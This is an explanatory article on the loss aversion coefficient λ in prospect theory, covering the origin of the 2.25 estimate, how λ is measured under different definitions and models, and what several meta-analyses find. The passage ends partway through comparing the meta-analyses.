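# The loss aversion coefficient λ: how it is measured and how large it is

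## What is the loss aversion coefficient, and where does 2.25 come from?

The loss aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), is the weight people give a loss relative to a gain of the same size when they choose between risks. It is a parameter of prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of what people actually choose rather than what a perfectly rational agent ought to choose. People are loss averse if λ is above 1, neutral if it is exactly 1, and loss tolerant if it is below 1.

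Suppose a person is offered a coin toss that loses them $100 on tails and wins them x dollars on heads. Anyone who cared only about the average result would play if x were 101. Many people want a good deal more, and prospect theory's main explanation is that losing $100 carries more weight with them than winning $100. Researchers most often put that extra weight at 2.25, a figure that comes from one experiment with 25 graduate students. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), a long and mostly theoretical paper, reported the experiment.

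### The model around λ

Prospect theory counts every outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually the person's current position. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, motivated this idea with a pair of problems. One group of 70 people read that they had received 1,000 and could take either a further 500 for certain or an even chance of a further 1,000; 84% took the certain 500. Another group of 68 read that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000; 69% gambled. The two problems are identical in terms of final wealth and differ only in the reference point. In many real decisions the reference point is less obvious, which Imai and Schmidt (2023), in *Loss Aversion*, give as one reason the concept is controversial.

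A value function, v, then turns each gain or loss of money into subjective value. It is curved, because the step from $100 to $200 feels larger than the step from $1,100 to $1,200, and the same goes for losses. It is also steeper on the loss side. Tversky and Kahneman wrote it like this:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and β set the curvature for gains and for losses. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, and the further it falls below 1, the faster extra dollars lose their effect. λ multiplies the whole loss side. The 2.25 estimate uses this definition of λ, though others exist.

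The remaining ingredient is probability weighting. The median participant in 1992 valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff, yet valued a 50% chance of $100 at only $36 (curvature accounts for part of that shortfall). So the model replaces each stated probability with a decision weight, using one function for gains, w+, and another for losses, w−. The gain version is

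w+(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the loss version has the same shape with its own exponent, δ.

The value of a coin toss that wins x or loses L is w+(0.5)·x^α − λ·w−(0.5)·L^β. The two terms are equal at the x that makes a person indifferent between playing and not playing, so we can use that x to solve for λ.

λ can be measured only with a mixed gamble, one that can end in either a gain or a loss. If someone chooses between losing $50 for certain and an even chance of losing $100, the comparison is between −λ·50^β and −λ·w−(0.5)·100^β. λ cancels, so the person makes the same choice whether λ is 1 or 10. In a choice among gains, λ doesn't enter at all. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*. For this reason, most of the questions in the 1992 experiment could provide no information about λ.

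### The claim before the number

Loss aversion was part of the theory thirteen years before the figure of 2.25 appeared. In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that "losses loom larger than gains" and that most people find symmetric bets, with an even chance of winning or losing the same sum, "distinctly unattractive", and more so as the stakes grow. From those two statements they derived that the value function must be steeper for losses. They also cited an analysis by Fishburn and Kochenberger of utility functions from thirty business decision makers, nearly all of which were considerably steeper for losses than for gains. They reported no experiment of their own on symmetric bets to support the claim, estimated no coefficient, and captioned their S-shaped curve "A hypothetical value function".

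Yechiam's review *Acceptable losses* argues that proponents of loss aversion over-interpreted the 1979 findings. According to the review, people in the early studies of utility overweighted very large losses but often did not overweight smaller ones, and later writers misdescribed some of those studies as evidence for loss aversion. If that is right, the case for loss aversion depends more on the 1992 measurements than their place in the literature suggests.

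### The 1992 experiment

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, 12 men and 13 women, none with special training in decision theory. Each student attended three one-hour sessions several days apart and received $25 regardless of their choices. Tversky and Kahneman defended the flat payment by saying that, in their experience and in a larger study by Colin Camerer, people who played for real money answered much like people who did not.

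Most of the experiment concerned 56 non-mixed gambles, 28 with only gains and 28 with only losses. A computer showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, together with its expected value and seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each sure amount, then did the same with seven new amounts spaced more closely together. The experimenters took the midpoint between the lowest accepted and the highest rejected amount as the gamble's cash value. The answers were noisy. Six of the gambles were repeated in a different session, and the correlation between the first and second answers averaged only 0.55 across students.

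Eight further problems tested loss aversion. In each, the student compared two coin tosses, one with both outcomes fixed and one with an adjustable prize x, and the experimenters looked for the x that made the two equally attractive. In the first four problems, both fixed outcomes were zero, so the student was deciding whether to accept the other toss at all.

| Problem | Fixed option (50/50) | Adjustable option (50/50) | Median x | Extra prize per dollar given up |
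|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | lose $25 or win x | $61 | 2.44 |
| 2 | $0 | lose $50 or win x | $101 | 2.02 |
| 3 | $0 | lose $100 or win x | $202 | 2.02 |
| 4 | $0 | lose $150 or win x | $280 | 1.87 |
| 5 | lose $20 or win $50 | lose $50 or win x | $112 | 2.07 |
| 6 | lose $50 or win $150 | lose $125 or win x | $301 | 2.01 |
| 7 | win $50 or win $120 | win $20 or win x | $149 | 0.97 |
| 8 | win $100 or win $300 | win $25 or win x | $401 | 1.35 |

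The median student's answer to the opening question was therefore $202. Tversky and Kahneman summarised problems 1 to 4 by saying that the gain had to be at least twice the loss, though it was slightly less than twice when the loss was $150. They concluded that the coefficient was about 2.

The last four rows give better evidence. Problem 7 is problem 5 with $70 added to every fixed amount, and problem 8 is problem 6 with $150 added. This removes every possible loss but leaves the gaps between the fixed amounts unchanged. In problem 5, students wanted an extra $62 of prize to put another $30 at risk. In problem 7, where the $30 came out of a gain, they wanted $29. A curve that bends smoothly through zero can't easily account for such an abrupt change over such small sums, but a curve with a kink at the reference point can. In problem 8, students wanted $1.35 of extra prize for each dollar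 taken out of a gain, which is further from one-for-one than in problem 7 but still well below the two-for-one rate in problem 6.

The 2.25 came from a separate step, in which Tversky and Kahneman fitted the value and weighting functions to each student's answers by nonlinear regression and reported the median of each parameter. The median λ was 2.25, the exponents α and β were both 0.88, and the weighting exponents were 0.61 for gains (γ) and 0.69 for losses (δ). They called estimating such a complex model "problematic", said they had therefore concentrated on the qualitative pattern, and presented the parameters as a compact description of the data.

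Only the first six of the 64 problems in the table contain a mixed gamble, so each student's λ depends directly on six answers. As Brown and colleagues point out, the paper also doesn't report a mean, standard error, range or any other measure of spread for λ, so a reader cannot tell whether most of the 25 students were close to 2.25 or whether they ranged from below 1 to above 5.

### Why 2.25 is not the ratio people ask for

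It is tempting to read λ = 2.25 as "people want $225 to risk $100". A short calculation shows why that is wrong. (The arithmetic is the writer's own, from the published medians; it does not appear in the 1992 paper.)

With γ = 0.61, the weight on a 50% chance of a gain, w+(0.5), is about 0.42. With δ = 0.69, the weight on a 50% chance of a loss, w−(0.5), is about 0.45. Setting the gain term of the coin toss equal to the loss term and solving for the ratio of gain to loss gives

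x / L = (λ · w−(0.5) / w+(0.5))^(1/0.88) = (2.25 × 0.454 / 0.421)^(1/0.88) ≈ 2.74

The slightly heavier weight on the loss raises the ratio from 2.25 to about 2.43. The gain must be larger still, at 2.74 times the loss, because each extra dollar of gain adds less value than the one before. Since the two exponents are equal, the model implies the same multiple at every stake, which means a gain of $274 against a loss of $100 and $411 against a loss of $150. The students' median answers were $202 and $280.

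The fitted model therefore overshoots the answers in all four of the simple problems, and it cannot reproduce a ratio that falls from 2.44 to 1.87 as the loss grows. With the other parameters at their medians, each of the four answers implies a λ between roughly 1.6 and 2.0, below the estimate of 2.25. It isn't clear why the regression gave a higher value. Medians taken one parameter at a time need not describe any actual person, so a formula that combines them can predict badly. But Tversky and Kahneman also report that fitting the model to the median answers gave essentially the same parameters, so this can't be the whole explanation.

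Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Four internal inconsistencies in Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) Cumulative Prospect Theory paper*, found a related mismatch in problem 7. The 1992 equations do not allow the better of two gains in a coin toss to carry more than half the weight, or the value of gains to curve upwards. Under these limits, someone who gives up $30 on the worse outcome must want at least $30 more on the better one, which puts x at $150 or above. The median was $149, so if the answers are taken at face value, at least half the students gave one that the theory rules out.

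A one-dollar miss is small given how noisy the answers were, and Regenwetter and colleagues say they are not judging the theory's validity. But the same kind of arithmetic as above, applied to the fitted medians, gives an x of about $169 in problem 7, $20 more than the median student wanted. λ plays no part in that problem, so the error must come from the curvature or the weighting. Both are used to calculate λ, so an error in either one shifts it.

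The figure of 2.25 is one parameter of the 1992 model, and what it implies about choices depends on the model's other parameters. The ratio of gain to loss that people require to accept a coin toss equals λ only if the value function is straight for both gains and losses and the two receive the same probability weight. With λ at 2.25, the 1992 model predicts a ratio of 2.74, while a model that meets those conditions predicts 2.25.

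### How the figure became a default

Anyone who simulates a market of loss-averse investors has to give λ a value, and for a long time 2.25 was the obvious choice. Brown and colleagues list a series of behavioural finance papers, starting in 2001, that they describe as using it. An early one, *Prospect Theory and Asset Prices* by Barberis, Huang and Santos, models investors who dislike falls in the value of their holdings, with the strength of that dislike depending on how their earlier investments went. The model helps to explain why stock returns are high on average, volatile and partly predictable.

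Critics of prospect theory also adopted the 1992 parameters. Regenwetter and colleagues complain that researchers commonly test the theory only at its 1992 median parameters and count each failed prediction against the whole theory, even though its equations allow parameters to vary widely between people.

By 2020, some finance modellers were uneasy about the estimates. Barberis and co-authors, quoted by Brown and colleagues, noted that the estimates were almost thirty years old, came from a small number of participants and had a large influence on the modellers' results, so it would be safer to rely on a wide range of studies. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) now provides that wider basis, with a mean of 1.955 across 607 published and unpublished estimates.

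## How is λ calculated from people's choices?

Researchers turn choices into a λ by assuming something about the rest of the model, so the same choice can give different values. Take a person who is exactly indifferent between nothing and a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. Solving the coin-toss equation for λ gives

λ = w+(0.5)·200^α / (w−(0.5)·100^β)

and the result depends on what goes into the formula:

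| Assumption | λ |
|---|---|
| Straight value function, equal weights on gain and loss | 2.00 |
| Both exponents 0.88, equal weights | 1.84 |
| Both exponents 0.88, weights from the 1992 experiment | 1.71 |
| Both exponents 0.5, equal weights | 1.41 |

The person behaves the same way in all four rows. A value function that bends more explains more of the person's caution, which leaves less for λ to explain.

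Accounting for probability weights can also raise λ. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, give the example of someone who is indifferent to a coin toss with equal stakes and so appears loss neutral. If that person weights the gain by 0.5 and the loss by only 0.4, λ is 1.25. The paper adds that the two weights are close on average but vary a good deal from person to person, so ignoring them distorts individual estimates more than group ones.

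Many researchers take the exponents from earlier work, but estimates of them differ between studies. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of prospect theory's other parameters from 166 papers. The averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so both curves bend more than the 1992 ones. Studies that used choice lists found less curvature than studies that asked for separate choices between two options, though other differences between the studies may explain this.

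### Three definitions of the coefficient

Researchers also disagree about what λ should measure. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) compares several definitions, three of which matter most here.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper suggests comparing the value of a loss with the value of a gain of the same size. The coefficient is the mean or median of −v(−x)/v(x) over the amounts x in the experiment. Their 1992 paper implicitly uses the same ratio at a single amount, one unit of money, where the ratio equals λ because 1 raised to any power is 1. In *An Index of Loss Aversion*, Köbberling and Wakker (2005) instead divide the slope of the value function just below the reference point by its slope just above, so their coefficient describes only the kink at that point.

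If α and β are equal, all three definitions give the same number. If they differ, the ratio of values at equal amounts becomes λ·x^(β−α). This ratio changes with x, so the 1992 coefficient depends on the unit of money.

Suppose α is 0.8, β is 0.9 and λ is 2 when amounts are in dollars. If a researcher re-enters the same data in cents, λ drops to 2 × 100^(−0.1), or about 1.26. In thousands of dollars, it would be about 4. All three versions of the model predict the same choices. λ differs because it compares a loss of one unit with a gain of one unit, and for this person losing one cent is only about 1.26 times as bad as gaining one cent is good.

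The choice of unit matters in practice because the average exponents from Imai and colleagues differ by 0.04. With those exponents and no probability weighting, the person who wants $200 to risk $100 has a λ of 1.32 when the amounts are in dollars and 1.10 when they are in cents.

The slope ratio doesn't depend on the unit, because changing the unit rescales both slopes equally. But it can be undefined for a power function, the usual choice of curve. If the exponents for gains and losses differ, the ratio approaches zero or infinity as the amounts shrink. An exponential value function has a definite slope on each side of zero, and the λ in its formula equals the slope ratio. Only 12% of the estimates that Imai and colleagues collected use an exponential function, while 82% use a power function.

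The other solution is to force α and β to be equal. Walasek and Stewart do this, for this reason, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*. Abdellaoui and colleagues tested the effect of this constraint by applying each student's exponent for gains to that student's losses as well. The median coefficient hardly changed, but 16 of the 48 students no longer counted as loss averse under the 1979 definition. The constraint therefore seems fairly safe for a group but quite unsafe for any one person.

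### Scoring a choice list

The quickest method is a short choice list. One version has six coin tosses. The possible win is always €6, and the possible loss rises from €2 to €7 in steps of €1. The person accepts or rejects each toss, and the researcher calculates λ by dividing €6 by the first loss the person rejects. Someone who accepts a loss of €3 and rejects a loss of €4 has a λ of 6/4, or 1.5.

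Those two choices show only that λ is between 1.5 and 2, so the score is the bottom of the range. A person who rejects every gamble on the list has a λ of at least 3, and a person who accepts every gamble has a λ of at most 0.86, but the choices don't show how far beyond those limits λ is. People who reject a gamble with a €4 loss but accept one with a €5 loss have no clear score.

The division also assumes a straight value function and equal weights. If the value function is a power function, the straight line needs the same correction at every stake. The common defence of the straight line, that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a few euros, therefore doesn't apply. With the 1992 exponents and weights, the score of 1.5 becomes 1.32.

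### Fitting a model to many choices

A researcher who collects dozens of choices can look for the parameter values that make the whole set most probable. People answer inconsistently, so the model needs a rule for noise as well as a rule for value. The common one makes the log-odds of accepting a gamble rise in proportion to the gamble's value. If the value function is straight and the weights are equal, this reduces to an ordinary logistic regression:

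log-odds of accepting = b₀ + b₁·gain − b₂·loss

λ is b₂/b₁, the effect of an extra dollar of loss relative to an extra dollar of gain. The constant b₀ captures a general inclination to accept or reject gambles whatever the amounts. Prospect theory has no such term, and many researchers leave it out.

Whether to include it matters a lot. Imagine two people, one with a λ of 2 and no general reluctance, who accepts a coin toss if the gain is more than twice the loss. The other weighs gains and losses equally but dislikes gambling, and wants the gain to beat the loss by at least $10. Both want $20 to risk $10. Now give them 64 coin tosses made from gains and losses between $6 and $20 in steps of $2, a set that Walasek and Stewart used in an earlier experiment. The two people firmly disagree about only one toss, the one that wins $14 or loses $6. On four more, one of them is indifferent while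 the other has a preference. With a little noise in the answers, the data can hardly tell a λ of 2 from a λ of 1. (The two people are the writer's own illustration.)

Walasek and Stewart studied this trade-off by simulating participants with known parameters. They generated choices over 100 coin-toss gambles, fitted the model to those choices, and compared the estimated λ with the true one. When the true value was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%. The share of gambles a participant accepted, however, was very stable. They advise researchers who use this task to count acceptances instead, although the count depends on the set of gambles and can't be compared with counts from another set.

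The errors matter most when a study links λ to something else about a person, such as brain activity. In another simulation, the true correlation between λ and a brain measure was 0.65, and each sample had 15 to 35 people. When estimated λs replaced the true ones, the median correlation was 0.10, and individual results ranged from −0.73 to 0.77.

Their results don't fully support the word "cannot" in their title. In a simulation with a true λ of 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 after 64 choices and 0.07 after 640. They call even the smaller spread poor, but an error of a few hundredths would be good enough for most purposes. But most of the studies they list asked for between 64 and 256 choices, and higher values of λ are harder to recover. More questions chosen to suit each person might help, but the paper cites evidence that the set of questions itself shifts the estimate,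 which would make people's λs hard to compare.

Two findings suggest that the general reluctance is real and not just a term that makes the regression fit better. When Walasek and Stewart refitted the data from their earlier experiments with b₀ fixed at zero, the fit became significantly worse for 15% to 48% of participants, depending on the experiment. They also cite evidence that people take a mixed gamble much more often when the alternative is "$0 for sure" than when they are asked to accept or reject it. The amounts are the same in both versions, so λ alone can't explain the difference, but a preference for leaving things as they are could. An accept-or-reject study that omits b₀ therefore counts some of this reluctance as loss aversion.

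### Measuring value without assuming a curve

Abdellaoui and colleagues set out to measure λ without assuming a formula for the value function or the weights. They interviewed 48 economics students in France for about an hour each. The payoffs were hypothetical and large, with losses of up to 100,000 francs for students whose income was about 8,000 francs a month. At each stage a computer narrowed down the amount or probability that made a student indifferent between two options. The procedure has four steps.

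1. Find the probability that carries a weight of exactly one half. The student first considers a 33% chance of losing 1,000 francs, with a loss of 600 otherwise. If the 600 shrinks to 100, how much larger can the 1,000 become before the gamble is no better than it was? Call the answer L1. The same question, starting from L1, gives a larger loss L2. Both increases offset the same improvement, so L1 is halfway in value between 1,000 and L2. The interviewer then looks for the probability p at which losing L1 for certain is as bad as losing L2 with probability p and 1,000 otherwise. That p has a weight of one half. A parallel set of questions does the same for gains. The median was 0.59 for losses and 0.60 for gains.

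2. Use p to halve losses. If a student is indifferent between a certain loss and a chance p of losing 100,000 francs, the certain loss is half as bad as losing 100,000. Repeated halving traces the whole loss side of the value function.

3. Connect losses to gains. Start from a loss A on the curve, and find the loss B for which a 50% chance of losing B is as bad as losing A for certain. Next find the gain C for which a coin toss between winning C and losing B is worth nothing. Finally, find the certain gain D that is as good as a 50% chance of C. D is then exactly as good as A is bad, and the unknown weights on 50% have cancelled out.

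4. Halve D repeatedly, as in step 2, to trace the gain side.

At the median, a gain had to be about 1.93 times as large as a loss to have the same value in the opposite direction. This is a ratio of amounts, and λ is a ratio of values. Since the curves fitted to the median answers had exponents of about 0.75, 1.93 translates into a λ of about 1.64. The coefficients for individual students depended heavily on the definition:

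| Definition of the coefficient | Loss-averse students (of 48) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of values at equal amounts (1979) | 39 | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Ratio of slopes at equal amounts | 30 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| Ratio of slopes at the reference point | 35 | 8.27 | 2.54 |
| Lowest value per franc lost / highest value per franc gained | 15 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| Lowest slope for losses / highest slope for gains | 13 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

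The definitions in the last two rows compare the flattest part of the loss curve with the steepest part of the gain curve. This is a very demanding test, and most students counted as neither loss averse nor gain-seeking. The medians below 1 therefore don't mean that the students cared more about gains. Only two students counted as gain-seeking under the first of these definitions, and one under the second.

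The ratio of slopes at the reference point has the strongest theoretical justification, but its estimates vary the most. The middle half of the students had coefficients between 0.98 and 6.04, and one student had a coefficient of 56. Abdellaoui and colleagues had to calculate the ratio from only the smallest gain and loss they measured, so a modest error in either could change it enormously.

The method still assumes that prospect theory is correct and that the reference point is zero. It also builds later questions from earlier answers. One of the consistency checks failed. The students stated how likely a win had to be for them to accept each of four gambles, which paired a gain with a loss of equal and opposite value. The theory implies the same probability for all four, but the medians ranged from 0.52 to 0.64.

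Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used a newer, shorter version with 266 students in Rotterdam, again with hypothetical payoffs. They started with a fixed gain and found the loss that balances it in a coin toss. They then found the certain gain worth as much as a 50% chance of that gain, and the certain loss worth as much as a 50% chance of that loss. This gives a matched pair without the search for p. Their overall coefficients ranged from 1.25 to 1.45, well below the 2.54 above, although they too define λ by the slopes at the reference point.

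### Why the mean is higher than the median

Once λ has been calculated for each person, the choice of average for the group matters because λ is a ratio. Someone with a λ of 2 weights losses twice as heavily as gains, and someone with a λ of 0.5 does the reverse. Their weightings are equal and opposite, so a fair summary of the pair would be 1, but their mean is 1.25. If a third person has a λ of 1, the mean is still 1.17, while the median is 1. Averaging the logarithms of λ and converting back also gives 1.

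Real samples are skewed in the same way, since λ can't fall below zero and has no upper limit. In the table above, the mean exceeds the median under all five definitions; under the 1979 definition, the mean is 2.04 and the median is 1.69.

Measurement error widens the gap. Walasek and Stewart say that accept-or-reject tasks can still estimate a group's mean well because individual errors average out, but this requires errors above and below the true value to balance. In their simulation with a true λ of 2.25, the lowest 30% of estimates were at least 0.26 too low, while the highest 30% were at least 0.37 too high. The mean of many such estimates is therefore likely to be somewhat too high, however many people take part, and the median is less affected. Brown and colleagues accordingly recorded whether each estimate they collected was a single λ for everyone's pooled choices, a mean of individual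 λs or a median.

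## What average do the meta-analyses find, and why do they differ?

Three research teams have pooled estimates of λ from many studies. One found an average of 1.31, another found 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model, and the third found 1.955. All are between 1 and 2.25, but they differ enough to affect which bets a person would accept. If value is linear for both gains and losses, and both get equal decision weights, a person with a λ of 1.31 will risk $100 for an even chance of winning $131, while a person with a λ of 1.955 needs a possible win of about $196.

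### What each team collected

Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) conducted a meta-analysis of brand-choice studies, which estimate how strongly shoppers react to a price above the one they had in mind (a loss) and to a price below it (a gain). In these studies, λ is the reaction to a loss divided by the reaction to a gain. According to Brown and colleagues, the meta-analysis covers 109 estimates from 33 studies, with an average λ of 1.49 in the basic model and 1.73 in a model that accounts for differences between studies. Those differences explained nearly all of the variation in the estimates, perhaps because the topic is so narrow. λ was lower when the reference point was external, such as another price on the shelf, than when it was internal, such as a remembered price. It was also lower in unpublished studies. Since these choices involve no gamble, the result is only indirect evidence about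 λ for risky choices.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, calculated new λs from the original data instead of using the ones other researchers had reported. They included only published experiments on mixed gambles whose data they could get. They left out experiments in which later questions depended on earlier answers, including interviews like those Abdellaoui and colleagues conducted, because they were concerned about how such questions would affect the fitting. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to every dataset, using a power function with one exponent for both gains and losses. Seventeen articles gave 19 estimates, with an average of 1.31.

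The published version appeared in 2024. According to The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry on loss aversion, its average is again 1.31, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.53, and the intervals for 12 of the 19 datasets include 1. The other seven intervals exclude 1, but Zeif and Yechiam (2022), citing the working paper in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, count six datasets with significant loss aversion. Either one of the seven was significantly loss tolerant or a result changed between versions. An interval that includes 1 doesn't show that people were loss neutral, because many of the individual estimates were imprecise.

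Brown and colleagues searched the most broadly. Their search of the Web of Science database in the summer of 2017 returned 1,547 papers, of which they read 714, and in February 2018 they asked for more on a mailing list for experimental economists. This gave them 607 estimates from 150 papers. Just over half of the studies were laboratory experiments. The others included field experiments, studies of stock prices and television game shows, and one study of monkeys. Brown and colleagues used each λ as reported, whatever the model or definition. They excluded studies that only compared buying and selling prices, because many of those researchers did not set out to estimate λ.

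### From 607 estimates to one average

Some papers reported both a mean and a median of individual λs. Keeping only the median in those cases leaves 522 estimates, with a median of 1.69, a mean of 1.97 and a maximum of 23.46.

A plain average weights imprecise estimates as heavily as precise ones. Brown and colleagues built a hierarchical model to address this and several other problems. The model treats each estimate as a draw from a paper and each paper as a draw from a wider population of papers. It has four main parts.

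1. Weight each estimate by its precision. Estimates with small standard errors count for more. The model also allows for real differences between studies (τ), which stops the most precise estimates from taking over. In the simplest version, τ is about 0.75, so an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a standard error of 1. Without τ it would count 100 times as much.

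2. Pull noisy estimates towards the mean. The simplest version does this with

   adjusted λ = (1 − ω) · reported λ + ω · overall mean, where ω = se² / (τ² + se²)

   Suppose two studies both report a λ of 4, and the overall mean is 1.81. If the first has a standard error of 0.15, its adjusted value is 3.9. If the second has a standard error of 1, its adjusted value is 2.6. (The two studies are the writer's own illustration.)

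3. Group the estimates by paper. Some papers contributed dozens of estimates, up to 53, often with the same method and sometimes with the same data. Treating these as independent would give such papers too much influence. The model therefore estimates a λ for each paper first, and it allows for the occasional outlier within a paper.

4. Let the values for papers follow a skewed curve. A normal distribution is symmetrical and extends below zero, where λ can't go. A log-normal distribution starts at zero and has a long right tail, like the real data.

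Adding these parts one at a time changes the average:

| Model | Mean λ | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates, normal distribution | 1.81 | 1.74 to 1.88 |
| Independent estimates, log-normal distribution | 1.83 | 1.75 to 1.91 |
| Grouped by paper, log-normal distribution | 2.05 | 1.91 to 2.21 |
| Grouped by paper, log-normal distribution, allowance for outliers | 1.955 | 1.820 to 2.102 |

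Grouping by paper makes the biggest difference, probably because papers with many estimates tend to report lower ones. Brown and colleagues prefer the last model because it fits best. The first model predicts too many values below 1 and hardly any above 4, though such high values are not rare.

Each interval assumes that its own model is right. The first interval ends at 1.88 and the third begins at 1.91, so switching to another reasonable model can move the average by more than the stated uncertainty.

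The 1.955 average also combines three kinds of estimate. When Brown and colleagues fitted the last model to each kind separately, the average was 1.73 for medians of individual λs, 1.84 for aggregate estimates and 2.40 for means of individual λs. So 1.73 is a better guide than 1.955 to the λ of a typical person in a typical study.

The papers did not report 192 of the standard errors. Brown and colleagues approximated 68 of them from other statistics and filled in the remaining 124 with a statistical model, which allowed them to include the 1992 estimate of 2.25. Filling in the 124 seems to have had little effect on the average, which is 1.962 without those estimates.

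### The average is precise, but the values are not close together

The interval from 1.820 to 2.102 describes the uncertainty about the average across papers. It narrows as the number of papers grows, even if they disagree widely. The parameter τ measures that disagreement and is 0.743 in the preferred model.

We can turn these two numbers into a range for single papers. (The calculation is the writer's own, and it treats both numbers as exact.) A log-normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ has a log-scale variance of

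σ² = ln(1 + τ²/m²) = ln(1 + 0.743²/1.955²) ≈ 0.135

so σ is about 0.37. The centre on the log scale is ln(1.955) − σ²/2, or about 0.60, which corresponds to a median λ of 1.83. Going 1.96σ to either side and converting back gives a range of about 0.9 to 3.75, which should contain 95% of the paper-level values.

The 1992 figure of 2.25 is outside the interval for the average but ordinary for a single paper. About 29% of papers would have a λ above it, and about 5% would have one below 1. A researcher who expects a new study to find a λ close to 1.955 because the interval is narrow will often be wrong. The range covers only differences between papers, and individual people within a study can differ a lot more.

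In a related analysis of all the data, Brown and colleagues attributed about 66% of the variation in λ estimates to differences between papers, 34% to differences between estimates within the same paper, and less than 1% to sampling error. Larger samples alone would therefore not make the estimates agree.

### Which features of a study matter

To find out what does separate the estimates, Brown and colleagues coded how each study had measured λ and on whom. They then estimated how much each feature shifts λ when the others stay the same. These are some of the results:

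| Feature | Compared with | Change in λ | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of individual λs | Mean of individual λs | −0.27 | −0.38 to −0.17 |
| Aggregate estimate | Mean of individual λs | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.13 |
| Field experiment | Laboratory experiment | +0.55 | −0.01 to 1.07 |
| General population | University population | +0.17 | −0.14 to 0.48 |
| Real money | Hypothetical money | −0.06 | −0.34 to 0.23 |
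| Straight value function | Power function, equal exponents | +0.19 | −0.18 to 0.54 |
| Ratio of slopes at the reference point | Tversky and Kahneman's definition | +0.25 | −0.23 to 0.66 |
| Study in Oceania | Study in Europe | −0.40 | −0.62 to −0.21 |

The clearest result concerns how researchers summarise λ, not loss aversion itself. The effect of using a field experiment is close to clear, while using real money seems to make little difference. The estimate for a linear value function has the expected sign, but the interval is too wide to be sure of the direction. The result for Oceania is hard to interpret because only seven of the 185 studies took place there.

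In their working paper, Brown and colleagues calculated that, together, the features they coded explained 14.4% of the variance between estimates. Most of the disagreement must come from something they didn't code, or coded too coarsely. They coded the type of task and reward, among other features, but not the size of the stakes or whether the gains and losses covered the same range.

### Do journals favour high values?

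If researchers leave studies with a λ near 1 unpublished, every average of the published values will be too high. The averages could also be too low. Brown and colleagues point out that some researchers may want to attack loss aversion, and that some journals may welcome results that agree with standard economics, where λ is 1.

They looked for bias with a funnel plot, a chart of each estimate against its standard error. Without bias, precise estimates should be close to the average and noisy ones should spread evenly on both sides of it. In their plot, many noisy estimates are far above the average and hardly any are far below it, while a large cluster of very precise estimates is well below the average. One possible reading is that the true λ is about 0.8 to 1 and journals accept noisier studies only if they report a higher value.

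Brown and colleagues favour a statistical explanation. Because λ has a floor at zero and no ceiling, groups with low λs have less room to vary than groups with high λs, so their standard errors are smaller. Consistent with this, the reported λ accounts for 51% of the variance in the standard errors in Brown and colleagues' data. The lopsidedness is also weaker among medians, which extreme individuals affect less.

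They also argue that the cluster of precise low values appears only among papers that reported their own standard errors, and that editors would hardly select papers on that basis. This argument is weaker than it looks because Brown and colleagues generated the 124 missing standard errors from λ itself, so those points can't provide independent evidence about how λ and its standard error are related. That leaves only 68 approximated values for comparison.

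If the statistical explanation is right, precision weighting gives low λs extra weight just for being low, which would make the average a little too low.

Comparing unpublished papers with published ones is a more direct check. In the working paper, the unpublished ones reported λs about 0.27 lower, or roughly 1.7. In the final version the difference is −0.25, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.15, so there may be no difference. Neumann and Böckenholt also found lower values in unpublished studies of brand choice, which makes it somewhat more likely that the difference is real.

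Brown and colleagues treat 1.7 as a lower bound because the true average must be a mixture of published and unpublished results. But the unpublished papers they found had all been written up and circulated. Results that nobody wrote up could be lower still, and no meta-analysis can include them. So 1.7 is better seen as a rough indication of how far correcting for publication bias might lower the average than as a strict limit.

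### Why 1.31 in one analysis and 1.96 in another?

Chance is not a good explanation. If Walasek and colleagues had drawn their 17 articles at random from the population of papers that Brown and colleagues describe, the average would have a standard error of about 0.743/√17, or 0.18. Their 1.31 is more than three and a half standard errors below 1.955. (This calculation is the writer's own.)

Timing probably doesn't explain the difference either, since the two teams worked at about the same time. Both analyses are now fairly old. Brown and colleagues published theirs in 2024, but it covers estimates from 1992 to 2017, so it misses later work such as the representative US surveys by Chapman and colleagues (2024), in which about half of the population was loss tolerant.

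Zeif and Yechiam suggest that the two analyses probably differ because they covered different literatures, tasks and versions of prospect theory. They don't test this explanation against the two datasets, but we can roughly check parts of it using Brown and colleagues' results.

The meta-analyses used different inclusion rules. Walasek and colleagues included only published experiments. Unpublished papers tend, if anything, to report lower λs, so excluding them should have raised the average. Excluding field experiments should have lowered it, but these make up only about 16% of the studies in the larger analysis. With λs 0.55 higher than those of other studies, they would raise its average by less than 0.1.

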